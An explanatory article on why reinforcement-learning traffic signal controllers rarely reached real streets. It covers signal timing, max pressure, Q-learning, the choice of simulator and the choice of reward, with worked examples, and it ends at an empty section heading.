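# Why a decade of reinforcement learning for traffic signals rarely reached real streets

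## How traffic signals are timed and what reinforcement learning offered

Traffic signals divide green time at a junction among streams of traffic that cannot safely cross at once. Most repeat a timetable or follow simple rules based on detectors in the road. Since about 2016, many researchers have tried reinforcement learning (RL) instead. An RL program sets the lights, receives a score for the traffic that results, and learns by trial and error to raise that score. Papers on these controllers often report large cuts in waiting or travel time, nearly all of them in simulated traffic. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, a 2021 survey by Wei, Zheng and colleagues, lists 21 representative controllers, one of them covering 2,510 signals, and names a simulator for each. Few RL controllers have run a real junction. Chen, Fang and Sadeh knew of no deployments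 when they reviewed the obstacles in *The Real Deal* (2022), although a few live trials had begun around 2020.

### Phases, cycles, splits and offsets

*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-way junction in a country that drives on the right. Cars turning right may go at any time, so the signals control eight movements, straight on and left from each of the four arms. Some of these conflict. For example, a northbound car going straight on would hit an eastbound one. A phase is a set of non-conflicting movements that get a green light together. The eight movements yield eight workable pairs, including two opposing straight-on streams, two opposing left turns, and both movements from a single arm.

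Each change of phase requires a yellow light, then a brief red on every arm, which together last 3 to 6 seconds, and the next queue needs a moment to get moving. Each green also has a minimum length so that pedestrians walking alongside the moving traffic can finish crossing. A signal that switched to serve each car as it arrived would spend much of its time changing phases.

The cycle is one full run through the phases, and the split is the share of the cycle that each phase gets. Engineers often calculate both with Webster's formula. Without its correction for surges inside the peak hour, it reads:

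C = N × L / (1 − V / (S × u))

Here C is the cycle length in seconds, N is the number of phases, and L is the time lost per phase. V is the sum of the hourly traffic in each phase's busiest lane. S is the number of cars per hour that one lane could pass on continuous green, and u is the share of capacity the engineer is willing to use. For example, a junction might run two phases, with left-turning cars waiting for a gap, and lose 4 seconds on each. If a lane can pass 1,800 cars an hour, the busiest lanes carry 960 cars north–south and 480 east–west, and u is 0.9, the cycle is 72 seconds. Subtracting the 8 lost seconds leaves 64 seconds of green. Dividing that two to one, in proportion to traffic, gives the north–south street about 43 seconds and the east–west street about 21.

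Near capacity, the formula is sensitive to traffic volume, and 6% more traffic doubles the recommended cycle from 72 to 144 seconds. If the engineer keeps the 72-second plan, the signal can serve at most 1,600 cars an hour in the busiest lanes combined, and above that the queue grows with every cycle. Too long a cycle also causes delay, because the average wait rises in proportion to the cycle's length.

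The offset is the interval between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start at the next. The simplest way to set it is to divide the distance between the junctions by the expected speed. For junctions 400 metres apart on a 50 km/h street, that gives 29 seconds, so cars released by one green light reach the next junction as its light turns green. This "green wave" needs the same cycle length at every junction along the street, and it helps only one direction. A refinement called Maxband searches for offsets that leave an equal band of green in both directions.

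Signal timing is meant to reduce delay, the extra time a trip takes compared with an unhindered one. The *Signal Timing Manual*, a standard American reference from the National Academies Press, counts the extra time of pedestrians and passengers as well as drivers.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time signals repeat a plan worked out in advance, either one plan all day or several that switch at set times. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends this for closely spaced downtown junctions where traffic is much the same every day. Fixed-time control is cheap, and neighbouring signals are easy to coordinate because the start of each green is fixed. It needs no detectors, so detector failures can't disrupt it, but it cannot respond to unexpected surges in traffic.

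Actuated control uses detectors and simple rules to lengthen or skip greens. Each green runs for a minimum time, then each car that passes a detector extends it slightly, until a long enough gap appears or the green reaches its maximum while someone is waiting for another phase. If no one is waiting for a phase, the controller skips it. FHWA rates this best for isolated junctions whose traffic varies widely over the day. The detectors cost money to install and maintain, and more cars may have to stop, because the controller does not hold a green for a group of cars coming from the junction upstream.

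Adaptive control continually recomputes signal timings from live traffic data. The British system SCOOT adjusts split, cycle and offset in small steps, using predicted delays and stops to estimate whether each change would help. The Australian system SCATS also adjusts coordinated timings from detector data. TRL sells SCOOT for networks and MOVA for isolated junctions in its *Intelligent Signal Control* range. These systems have been in use for decades, so a learned controller competes with them as well as with preset timings.

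Wei and colleagues wrote in their 2019 survey that SCOOT and SCATS rely heavily on plans that engineers design by hand, and that many junctions lack the necessary detectors or have badly maintained ones. They showed that the cycle length at one downtown junction in Hangzhou, China, hardly changed all day. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a central computer becomes a burden as the network grows, and that its failure can stop coordination over a large area.

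### The max-pressure rule

Max pressure needs no central computer. The idea came from radio networks, where Tassiulas and Ephremides showed in 1992 that each node could decide for itself which link to activate by comparing its own queue with its neighbours'. Two groups carried it over to traffic signals independently, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues in 2012 and Pravin Varaiya in 2013. At each decision the controller gives every movement a weight. For cars going from road l to road m, the weight is:

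w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σₚ r(m,p) × x(m,p)

The first term, x(l,m), is the number of cars waiting to make the movement. The sum covers the queues on road m, which those cars would join, and r(m,p) is the share of drivers on m who go on to road p. The pressure of a phase adds up the weights of its movements, each multiplied by the rate at which that movement can discharge cars:

P(phase) = Σ c(l,m) × w(l,m)

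The phase with the highest pressure gets the green.

Suppose 14 cars are waiting to go east. On the road beyond the junction, 15 cars are queuing to go straight on, 10 to turn left and 10 to turn right, and drivers there split 60%, 20% and 20% among those movements. The downstream term is 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 13, so the eastbound weight is 14 − 13 = 1. Westbound, 5 cars are waiting and the downstream term is 1, so the weight is 4. On the other street, 10 northbound cars have a downstream term of 2 and 8 southbound cars have one of 6, so the weights are 8 and 2. If all movements discharge at the same rate, the north–south street gets the green, with a total weight of 10 against 5. Slightly more cars are waiting east–west (19 against 18), but the eastbound cars would only move to the back of another queue.

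Varaiya proved that the rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any controller could do so. Al Asif and colleagues set out the argument using the sum of the squared queues across the network. For any level of traffic that the network could in principle serve, the expected change in this sum over one step is at most k minus ε times the size of the queues, where k and ε are constants. When the queues are large, the second term dominates and the sum tends to shrink, so the long-run average size of the queues cannot exceed k/ε. This bound can be large, so the proof does not guarantee short waits.

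The proof also assumes that cars reach the next queue the moment they leave the last one, that every road can hold any number of cars, that each turn has its own queue, and that the proportions of drivers turning each way never change. Real roads fill up and block the junction behind them, lanes serve more than one turn, and drivers change route. Al Asif and colleagues conclude that the radio algorithm needs substantial modification before it suits traffic. Some variants have nonetheless reached real streets. In a field trial that Mercader and colleagues reported in 2020, a version based on travel times cut travel time by 4% compared with an optimised fixed-time plan.

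### The same junction as a learning problem

In RL, the state is a description of the junction at one moment, usually the queue lengths and the current phase. The action is the signal decision. Wei and colleagues distinguish four kinds in their 2021 survey: setting how long the current phase lasts, setting its share of a fixed cycle, deciding whether to move on to the next phase in a fixed order, or picking any phase. After the action, the controller receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, such as the negative of the queue length. The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into an action.

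A greedy policy, which takes the best immediate reward every time, can do badly, since a decision now changes the queues that later decisions will face. RL therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward a little more the later it comes. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return to expect from taking that action and then choosing the best action every time afterwards:

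Q(s,a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s,a) × ( r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) )

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability Pr. The large brackets contain the immediate reward r and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. Once the Q-values are right, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

In this example, a controller chooses between two phases at a junction every 10 seconds. North–south has the green, with 2 cars queuing there and 9 queuing east–west. Over the next 10 seconds, one more car will arrive north–south and two east–west. One car leaves every 2 seconds from the street with the green, and switching phases wastes 6 seconds. The reward is minus the number of cars still queuing at the end, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The controller has already learned an estimate of each next state's value.

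| Action | Queue north–south | Queue east–west | Reward | Estimated value of next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep north–south green | 0 | 11 | −11 | −65 | −11 + 0.9 × (−65) = −69.5 |
| Switch to east–west | 3 | 9 | −12 | −60 | −12 + 0.9 × (−60) = −66 |

The controller switches because −66 is higher than −69.5. With γ at zero, it would have kept the green, which scores one car better over the next 10 seconds but leaves all the delay from switching for later. Max pressure needs no training and, assuming the roads beyond are clear, would also have switched, because 9 is more than 2. A learned controller therefore has to justify its training by doing better in harder cases than this one.

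The program learns its Q-values from experience. Abdulhai, Pringle and Karakoulas (2003) applied one method, Q-learning, to a single junction in *Reinforcement Learning for True Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. In Q-learning, the program compares its old estimate with what happened and moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the new evidence. Suppose the switch above turned out worse than expected, with a reward of −14 and a next state worth −62. The new evidence is −14 + 0.9 × (−62) = −69.8, so a training rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from −66 to about −66.4. The program also has to try actions that look inferior, since otherwise it would never find out that one of them is better. Abdulhai and colleagues got good results when it took the best-looking action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.

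Their junction was a simulated crossing of two two-lane roads with no turning traffic. The state consisted of the four queue lengths and the time since the last change. Once a second, within limits, the program chose whether to keep the phase or change it. The penalty was the delay since the previous decision, adjusted so that one very long queue counted for more than several moderate ones. Performance stabilized after 200 to 400 practice runs, each a two-hour rush. With steady traffic, the learned controller did about as well as a fixed-time plan. When the flows varied more, its delays were 38–44% of the fixed-time ones. The engineers compared it only with the fixed-time plan because, they argued, actuated signals in heavy congestion behave much like fixed-time ones, with every green running to its maximum.

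### From Wiering to 2026

Research on reinforcement learning for traffic signals goes back to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light control* (Wiering, 2000). In Wiering's scheme, which *Intelligent Traffic Light Control* (Wiering, 2003) explains for a general reader, each waiting car reports its place in the queue and its destination, and the light estimates how much time a green would save that car over the rest of its trip. In a simulator written by his project at Utrecht University, this cut average waiting by at least 10% in fairly busy traffic, and Wiering was already planning to take it to Dutch streets. Abdulhai and colleagues also published their Toronto experiment in 2003. By 2013 the Toronto group had MARLIN, a system for whole networks. El-Tantawy and Abdulhai presented it as the successor to SCATS and SCOOT in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning For Integrated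 Network (MARLIN) of Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers*. They ran it in simulated versions of Toronto and nearby Burlington and connected it to real signal hardware in the laboratory. Deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values, was applied to traffic signals from around 2016 in work such as *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control* (Van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2016), and the number of papers rose sharply. The first live trials began in about 2020. Papers kept appearing through 2026, including *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) in March and *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of benchmarks for the step from simulation to reality, in September. In April, *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) still listed unexpected demand and unfamiliar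 road networks among the key challenges for practical deployment.

### Why researchers took to it

Much of RL's appeal was that it seemed not to need a model of traffic, which conventional methods require and somebody has to build. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the example of systems that predict when cars will reach a junction from when they left the previous one. Side streets and driveways in between may add or remove cars, and a general model cannot capture all of them. Q-learning also does not assume, as Webster's formula does, that cars arrive at a steady rate. It estimates the value of a decision from its results at the junction where it applies, and it can keep adjusting as traffic changes.

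Reinforcement learning also appealed because richer traffic data was becoming available. A wire loop in the road detects a car only as it passes over, but by 2019 Wei and colleagues could cite data from street cameras, navigation apps, ride-hailing fleets and cars that transmit their own position. Deep learning made such detailed input usable. A table with one row for every combination of four queues of up to 30 cars already has 923,521 rows, but a neural network can estimate the values without visiting every combination. Wei and colleagues argued that ordinary machine learning from past records would not work, because existing signals follow preset plans and the records therefore contain too few examples of good and bad alternatives. To learn what a different timing does, a system has to try it. Programs that learned by trial and error had meanwhile beaten the best human players at Go and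 poker, which made the method look ready for practical use.

In their 2021 survey, Wei and colleagues described RL as learning by trial and error "in the real environment", but every controller in their table is listed with a simulator. The Toronto experiment suggests why trial and error is hard to do on real streets. Four hundred practice runs of a two-hour rush, at one rush a day, would take more than a year at a single small junction, and in the early months the lights would change more or less at random in front of real drivers. Chen and colleagues explain more generally that deep RL needs a great many interactions, which are expensive to collect on real roads, so researchers generate them in simulators.

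A simulator, though, is itself a model of traffic. Somebody has to write rules for how drivers accelerate, keep their distance and change lanes, and fit those rules to a particular place. RL was supposed to do without a hand-built model, but the controller learns inside one, and any mistake in the model can end up in the policy. Abdulhai and colleagues had planned from the start to train their controllers on a simulator and let them keep learning on the street, with experiments small enough that no driver would notice an obviously wrong light. They left it to further tests to determine how closely the simulated traffic would have to match real traffic.

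## Choosing a traffic simulator

The Toronto experiment suggested that a single junction could not give an RL controller enough practice. Even a whole city, sampled once a minute, yields only 1,440 samples a day, which is too few to train a neural network well, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CityFlow*, which introduced the simulator of that name.

In *LibSignal*, Mei, Lei and colleagues (2022) trained several RL controllers for 200 simulated hours each. At a single junction in Cologne, the one trained by deep Q-learning got cars through in 50 seconds on average, against 57 for max pressure. Two others, trained by a different method, took more than 1,100 seconds and let through about 160 cars in an hour, against 2,000 for max pressure. With longer training, one of these two reached its best result only in its 1,992nd simulated hour, which would take 83 days of nonstop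 practice on a real street. Anyone who wants to train a controller therefore has to choose a simulator first.

### How a simulator moves a car

RL researchers have used SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) more than any other traffic simulator. It is an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center that dates from 2001. It is microscopic, meaning it tracks every vehicle separately. At each step, normally one second long, it updates each car's speed based on the car ahead.

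Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain the default rule, which Stefan Krauß devised in the 1990s. A driver should always be able to stop behind the car in front, even if that car brakes. In symbols:

v² / 2b + vτ ≤ V² / 2b + g

Here v is the driver's own speed, V is the speed of the car ahead, and b is the rate at which both can brake. The time τ is the headway that the driver tries to keep, and g is the gap between the cars, not counting the 2.5 metres that SUMO's cars leave when standing. The left side is the distance the driver needs to stop. The right side is the distance the car ahead needs, plus the gap. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

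v_safe = −bτ + √( (bτ)² + V² + 2bg )

The car then takes the lowest of the safe speed, the speed limit, and the speed it could reach by accelerating for one step. Finally, the program subtracts a random amount to represent imperfect driving.

Suppose a car is doing 9 m/s, 8 metres behind one doing 10 m/s. With SUMO's default braking rate of 4.5 m/s² and headway of 1 second, the safe speed is −4.5 + √(20.25 + 100 + 72), or about 9.4 m/s. This is lower than both the 11.5 m/s the car could accelerate to and the speed limit of 13.9 m/s, so the car drives at 9.4 m/s. If the random slowdown term subtracts 0.5 m/s, the car moves 8.9 metres in that second. SUMO's current code calculates braking distances in discrete steps, but the reasoning is the same. Like SUMO, CityFlow uses a modified Krauß rule.

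Cars in SUMO change lanes to reach the lane for their next turn or to overtake. In CityFlow they change lanes only to follow their route, according to Chen, Carley and colleagues (2023), who compared the two simulators in *Purpose in the Machine*. During a lane change, the program puts a copy of the car, a "shadow vehicle", in the new lane, and the cars behind keep their distance from it. CityFlow deletes the original when the change is complete.

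A queue at a red light clears by the same car-following rule. The first car accelerates, the gap behind it grows, and the second car's safe speed rises above zero one step later. How fast the queue leaves depends on the headway between cars, which SUMO's documentation gives as (length + minimum gap) / s + τ for cars at a steady speed s. With the default values, the headway is 7.5 / s + 1 seconds. At 30 km/h this is 1.9 seconds, or about 1,900 cars per lane per hour, which matches the usual figure in a University of Idaho manual. At 50 km/h it falls to 1.54 seconds, or about 2,340 cars per lane per hour.

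The difference matters near capacity. The 72-second plan in the earlier example could serve 1,600 cars an hour if each lane passed 1,800 an hour on continuous green, and 2,080 if each lane passed 2,340. A simulated junction might therefore have spare capacity when the real one was full. Real sites also vary. TRL Software's *saturation flow food for thought* classes a site as poor if parked vehicles, pedestrians or turning traffic interfere with the flow. Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements from a particular place.

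### Coarser models

Macroscopic models treat traffic as a flow, with a density and a speed on each stretch of road, instead of simulating individual cars. Mesoscopic models lie in between. SUMO's mesoscopic version simulates individual vehicles but moves them from one queue to the next without calculating each car's speed second by second. According to SUMO's *Meso* page, it runs up to 100 times faster than the microscopic version, but it handles junctions and lane changes more crudely. Ni, Akopian and colleagues (2026) describe the mesoscopic version's limitations and propose an alternative in *Revisiting mesoscopic traffic flow simulation in SUMO*.

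Most RL work has used microscopic simulators, partly because controllers often use details such as the speed or position of each approaching car, which flow models do not include.

### SUMO, CityFlow and the commercial packages

Zhang and colleagues built CityFlow for speed. On a grid of 900 junctions with tens of thousands of vehicles, they found that SUMO simulated about three seconds of traffic per second of computing, while CityFlow, running on eight processor threads, simulated 72. Hangzhou has about 1,200 junctions of major roads, so SUMO was too slow for the city-wide training they wanted to do.

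On small networks, much of SUMO's slowness comes from its connection to the learning program. The standard interface, TraCI, passes every query between two separate programs. Mei and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning controller at one junction in 41 minutes with CityFlow and in more than eight hours with SUMO through TraCI. With Libsumo, a faster interface, SUMO needed 62 minutes. SUMO remained slower on their 196-junction Manhattan network, where they could not train any RL controller with it in an acceptable time.

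SUMO has a stronger record with traffic engineers than CityFlow. Ault and Sharon (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, chose SUMO because the transport community widely accepts it and had not rigorously calibrated or evaluated CityFlow. They took their test roads from existing SUMO models of the German cities Cologne and Ingolstadt, which have calibrated traffic. Researchers had compared vehicle counts and crossing times in the Ingolstadt model with road detector readings.

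CityFlow's developers checked it against SUMO instead. Average trip times in the two simulators differed by between 0.04% and 1.06%. But the developers tested flows of only 100 to 500 vehicles an hour, and the difference was largest at the highest flow. Trips took 41 to 46 seconds at every flow, so the cars were hardly delaying one another. Signal control matters most when traffic is heavy enough for cars to delay one another.

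Vissim, from the German company PTV, and Aimsun are well-known commercial packages that consultants use to assess road schemes. Vissim has its own car-following models, and PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 99 model parameters* explains which setting most affects how many cars a lane can carry. Engineers need this kind of guidance to calibrate a junction. Vissim's faster mesoscopic mode requires an additional licence. Licences are a practical obstacle for a research group that wants to run many copies at once and let others repeat its experiments.

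CityFlow spread mainly among machine-learning groups. Of 21 RL methods that Mei and colleagues listed in June 2022, ten used CityFlow and eleven used SUMO. All ten CityFlow papers came from general artificial-intelligence or data-mining conferences. All seven papers from journals or conferences on intelligent transport used SUMO. CityFlow was fast, had a Python interface made for RL, and came with data sets that anyone could download. *Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (2020) gives speed as the reason for choosing it over SUMO.

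### What the "real-world" data sets contain

Papers that use CityFlow usually report results on "real-world" data from 12 junctions in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou and 196 on Manhattan's Upper East Side. *CoLight* (2019), which introduced a controller of the same name, describes how the researchers built these datasets. The road layouts come from OpenStreetMap, a public map. The traffic data for Hangzhou and Jinan come from roadside cameras. The New York data come from taxi records, which contain only the start and end of each trip, so the researchers assigned every taxi the shortest path. They kept only the trips that fell within the area.

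The data sets' documentation, *Benchmark dataset*, lists further simplifications. In the Hangzhou grid, every approach has one lane each for turning left, going straight and turning right. The number of cars comes from the cameras, but the researchers used fixed shares of 10% turning left, 60% going straight and 30% turning right, which they estimated from taxi GPS data. For the single-junction sets from Hangzhou, they applied the same shares and then deleted the right-turning cars, because the signals do not control them. On a real street, those cars take up road space and may have to wait for pedestrians.

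The data therefore give realistic arrival counts on idealised roads. *CoordLight* (2026) and *VLALight* (September 2026) still used the same three networks. *CoordLight* describes the networks' junctions as "homogeneous and regular".

### Tests of whether the simulators agree

Chen and colleagues, from the same Carnegie Mellon group as *The Real Deal*, thought CityFlow's original check was too narrow because it compared average trip times, while an RL controller learns from what happens in each lane at each moment. They ran SUMO and CityFlow side by side and compared them vehicle by vehicle and lane by lane.

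They varied the car-following model, the gap that drivers accept when changing lanes, and the type of driver. The six driver types ranged from "aggressive young", with a headway of 1.0 seconds, to "courteous old", with 1.9 seconds. With two road networks in each experiment, this made 300 combinations, which they ran nine times each. The first experiment compared a free-flowing grid of 16 junctions with a congested one. The second compared one junction in Ingolstadt with a stretch of seven. Routes and departure times were the same in both simulators, and the signals ran a fixed-time plan.

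The difference between the simulators was significantly greater than zero on all eight measures, including waiting time, queue length, speed and the spread of vehicles over the network. This is a weak test because the measured differences cannot be negative, so any mismatch pushes their average above zero. Two runs of SUMO with different random numbers would probably fail it too. The pattern of the differences is more useful. The mismatch in travel and waiting times was less than half as large on the free-flowing grid as on the congested one. Replacing CityFlow's version of the Krauß rule with SUMO's generally made no significant difference, so the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in lane changing, junction behaviour or SUMO's randomness.

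Chen and colleagues could not establish which simulator was closer to real traffic. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since researchers use simulators in place of real data but need real data to validate them. Because they did not train any controllers, they could not measure how much the mismatch affects a learned policy. They suggested training first in CityFlow for speed and then continuing in SUMO.

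Mei and colleagues built LibSignal, a software library that converts roads and traffic between the two simulators so that researchers can run the same controllers in both. To bring the results closer together, they gave both simulators the same yellow and red times, filled in missing routes, and stopped SUMO's drivers from changing route mid-trip. They call this calibration, but they fitted one simulator to the other and used no measurements from real streets.

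The table shows average travel times in seconds for the 16 Hangzhou junctions. SOTL (self-organising traffic lights) is a simple rule that extends a green light while cars are approaching.

| Controller | CityFlow | SUMO before calibration | SUMO after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | 365 | 255 | 350 |
| SOTL | 354 | 390 | 387 |
| Fixed-time, 10-second greens | 689 | 301 | 535 |

Calibration brought the simulators closer, and Mei and colleagues concluded that the calibrated simulators ranked the controllers consistently. In Hangzhou, though, SOTL came first in CityFlow and max pressure in SUMO. The simulators' results also conflict on the simplest decision, how long a fixed green should last. Lengthening it from 10 to 30 seconds cut travel time from 689 to 576 seconds in CityFlow but raised it from 535 to 581 seconds in SUMO.

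The calibration results for the single Cologne junction contain an apparent error. They list SOTL at about 50 seconds in both simulators, but the paper reports those figures elsewhere for the deep Q-learning controller. In the main results, SOTL's figure is 1,359 seconds in CityFlow and 278 in SUMO. It ranks last of the three controllers in both simulators, but its CityFlow figure is about five times as high.

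### LightSim's case for a simpler model

Su and Deng (2026), in *LightSim*, argue that most of this detail is unnecessary. Signal timing depends on how queues form and clear, they say, and a macroscopic model from the 1990s, the cell transmission model, describes that directly. It divides each lane into short cells and tracks only the density k of cars in each. In one second a cell can send or receive, per lane:

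send = min( v_f × k, Q )

receive = min( Q, w × (k_j − k) )

Here v_f is the speed of free traffic, Q is the most cars that can pass per second, k_j is the density of a standing queue, and w is the speed at which a jam spreads backwards. The flow between two cells is the smaller of what the first can send and what the second can receive, or zero if the light is red.

Su and Deng use 13.89 m/s for v_f, 0.5 cars a second for Q, 0.15 cars a metre for k_j and 5.56 m/s for w. A cell with 0.05 cars a metre could send 0.5 cars in a second. If the next cell is nearly full, at 0.12 cars a metre, it can receive only 5.56 × 0.03 = 0.17 cars, so that is how many move forward. The model allows fractions of a car because it does not represent cars individually.

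LightSim simulates a single junction about four times as fast as SUMO. On a grid of 64 junctions SUMO is slightly faster, because LightSim is written in Python and SUMO in C++. Training each of three common RL algorithms at one junction took about two minutes in LightSim and 7 to 13 minutes in SUMO.

Su and Deng report that LightSim preserves SUMO's ranking of controllers, and some of their results support this. At a single junction, the three RL algorithms finished in the same order in both simulators when the reward was based on queues. On a street of five junctions, max pressure came first among the three controllers tested in both simulators, but the other two changed places, and all three were within 0.3% of each other in LightSim. Every controller let through about 3,540 cars an hour at the single junction in both simulators, but traffic there was below capacity, so nearly any controller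 would have served almost all of it.

Other results contradict the claim. On a grid of 16 junctions in LightSim, SOTL served the most cars, followed by fixed-time control and then max pressure. In SUMO the order was reversed. Two RL algorithms trained on such a grid also swapped places, which Su and Deng attribute to differences in how they set up the learning problem in each simulator. They accept that absolute delays are not comparable. Fixed-time control on the five-junction street caused an average delay of 0.7 seconds in LightSim and 24.7 seconds in SUMO.

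A small omission in a simulator can greatly change the measured delay. The basic model lets a queue leave at full speed the moment the light turns green. When Su and Deng added a two-second start-up period and random arrivals, the average delay under max pressure with a 5-second minimum green rose from 1.1 to 40.7 seconds, because the controller kept switching and each switch now lost 7 seconds. With a 15-second minimum green, the delay rose only from zero to about half a second.

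### What most simulations leave out

CityFlow has no pavements, cycle lanes, pedestrians, cyclists, buses or emergency vehicles. SUMO supports all of these, but a study includes them only if the researchers add them. When a SUMO simulation has pedestrian signals, cars slow down for them, whereas cars in CityFlow drive through at normal speed. Mei and colleagues could not remove this difference by calibration.

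Blocked lanes are missing too. In the format that *CoLight* describes, a traffic data set lists an origin, a time and a destination for each vehicle, but not events such as a delivery van closing a lane for ten minutes.

Simulated drivers also make few mistakes. SUMO's drivers slow down at random, and users can vary the drivers' braking and headway, but the standard rule keeps each car from hitting the one ahead. Erdmann and Wagner explain that users who want rear-end collisions have to create them, for example by making drivers misjudge distances or follow too closely. Under the usual settings, signal changes never cause crashes during training, so a controller cannot learn to avoid them.

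### The defence that only the ranking matters

Supporters of simple simulators reply that a simulator only needs to rank controllers correctly, even if it predicts delay incorrectly, so that researchers know which ones to develop further. Mei and colleagues say they emphasize relative performance, and Su and Deng offer LightSim for quick experiments before testing in a more detailed simulator. The argument is reasonable for errors that affect all controllers alike. If simulated drivers are all a little too quick, every controller looks better than it should, but the ranking may stay the same.

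A simulator can rank controllers wrongly when its errors favour one kind of controller. Leaving out start-up time, for example, helps controllers that switch often, as max pressure did in LightSim. RL makes this problem more likely because training rewards any behaviour that works in the simulator, even if it works only because of a mistake in the model. On a street of three junctions in Cologne, MPLight, a learned controller based on pressure, came first in CityFlow with an average of 53 seconds. In SUMO, MPLight averaged 96 seconds and simple max pressure averaged 60.

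A ranking of controllers also leaves out the size of the gain, which a city needs to know before it pays for new equipment. In the Hangzhou results above, switching from 10-second fixed greens to max pressure cuts travel time by 47% in CityFlow, 35% in calibrated SUMO and 15% in uncalibrated SUMO. Mei and colleagues had no measurements from those 16 junctions under either controller, so nobody can tell from their results which figure is closest to the truth.

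## Choosing what the controller is rewarded for

Once the controller has a simulator to practise in, its designers must choose the reward, which is the number it tries to raise. Papers usually judge a finished controller by average travel time, the mean time that vehicles take to cross the area. Rewarding shorter travel times would be natural, but a car's travel time is known only after the car has left, when the signal has already made many decisions. If a car needed 90 seconds to get through and the controller decided every 5 seconds, 18 decisions contributed to the result, and the total does not show which of them were bad. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, describe this as a credit assignment problem.

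In their 2019 survey, Wei and colleagues write that travel time also depends on how fast cars can drive on an empty road, and that the controller usually does not know where drivers are going. *Back to Basics* (2021) says that average travel time is available only at the end of a simulated run, and generally not at all outside a simulator.

Researchers use a proxy as the reward, something they can measure at each step and expect to change with travel time. A 2022 systematic review by Noaeen and colleagues, quoted by Chen and colleagues, found that the reward was queue length in 30% of papers, delay in 13%, waiting time in 9%, the number of vehicles in 6% and throughput (the number of cars that get through) in 4%.

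### The usual proxies

Suppose three cars have been standing at a red light for 40, 20 and 5 seconds. A fourth is approaching them at 10 km/h on a 50 km/h road, and two cars are queuing in the lanes leading out of the junction. The main proxies would have the following values at this moment.

| Proxy | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σ q | −3 |
| Waiting time | −Σ w | −65 |
| Approximate delay | −Σ δ × (1 − s / s_max) | −3.8 |
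| Pressure | −(Σ q_in − Σ q_out) | −1 |

q is the number of cars standing in a lane, w is how long a car has waited so far, s is its speed, s_max is the speed limit, and δ is the length of a step, which is one second here. The creeping car adds nothing to the queue, but it loses 0.8 seconds every second, so it adds 0.8 to the delay. Ault and Sharon use this approximation because the true delay caused by a signal can only be computed afterward.

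*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) gives this pressure formula for MPLight. The max-pressure rule gives green to the phase with the most pressure, whereas this reward penalises the pressure that remains. Taken literally, the formula also rewards the controller for long queues on the exit lanes, since 3 cars on the entry lanes and 10 on the exit lanes would score +7. Penalising the absolute value of the pressure would remove that incentive.

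Some papers reward the change in one of these quantities since the last decision. Others add several together with weights, as in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026):

r = −0.7 × waiting / 200 + 0.2 × speed / 20 − 0.1 × fuel / 100

The divisors bring the three quantities into similar ranges. With these values, driving 1 m/s faster on average adds as much to the reward as waiting 2.9 seconds less. The paper's text, however, gives the speed divisor as 15 rather than 20, which would change the 2.9 seconds to 3.8. Traffic theory does not determine how much speed should count relative to waiting. Some rewards have even more terms. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) lists one by Hu and Li with six, including penalties for changing phase and for serving the minor street.

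In their 2021 survey, Wei and colleagues warn that a small change in one of the reward's weights can lead to dramatically different results. Some terms, though, serve nearly the same purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), removing the waiting term from a reward raised average delay by 10.3% and removing the queue term raised it by 17.5%, but removing both raised it by 175.5%.

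### Why queues add up to waiting time

In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers could drop the weights in the reward, because a controller that minimises queue length also minimises travel time. The proof adds up the same waiting in two ways, by car and by second. Suppose three cars wait at a red light for 6, 4 and 1 seconds, and all leave together. The queue in each of the six seconds is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 cars. The waiting times and the queue lengths both add up to 11, because each second that a car waits adds one to the queue in that second.

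If N cars pass through a junction during a period of T seconds, and the average queue is q̄, the cars together wait T × q̄ seconds. The average travel time is therefore:

average travel time = (T × q̄) / N + l / μ

Here l is the length of the road and μ is the speed of an unobstructed car. The signal cannot change T, N, l or μ, so minimizing the average queue also minimizes average travel time.

Zheng and colleagues compared rewards in the SUMO simulator with steady traffic. A controller rewarded for short queues got cars through in 31.7 seconds on average, compared with 33.2 seconds when the reward was based on the number of vehicles, 37.3 for waiting time and 105.6 for delay. Adding any of the other three measures to the queue reward made trips longer than using queue length alone.

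The proof sets the discount factor γ to 1, so a second of waiting counts the same whenever it happens. It counts every car from the first arrival to the last departure and assumes that a car is either standing still or driving at full speed. Two surveys that share several authors with the paper state the conclusion without these conditions. The 2019 survey states that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time. The 2021 survey makes the same claim for queue length at a single junction and for pressure at several junctions.

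### One car on a side road

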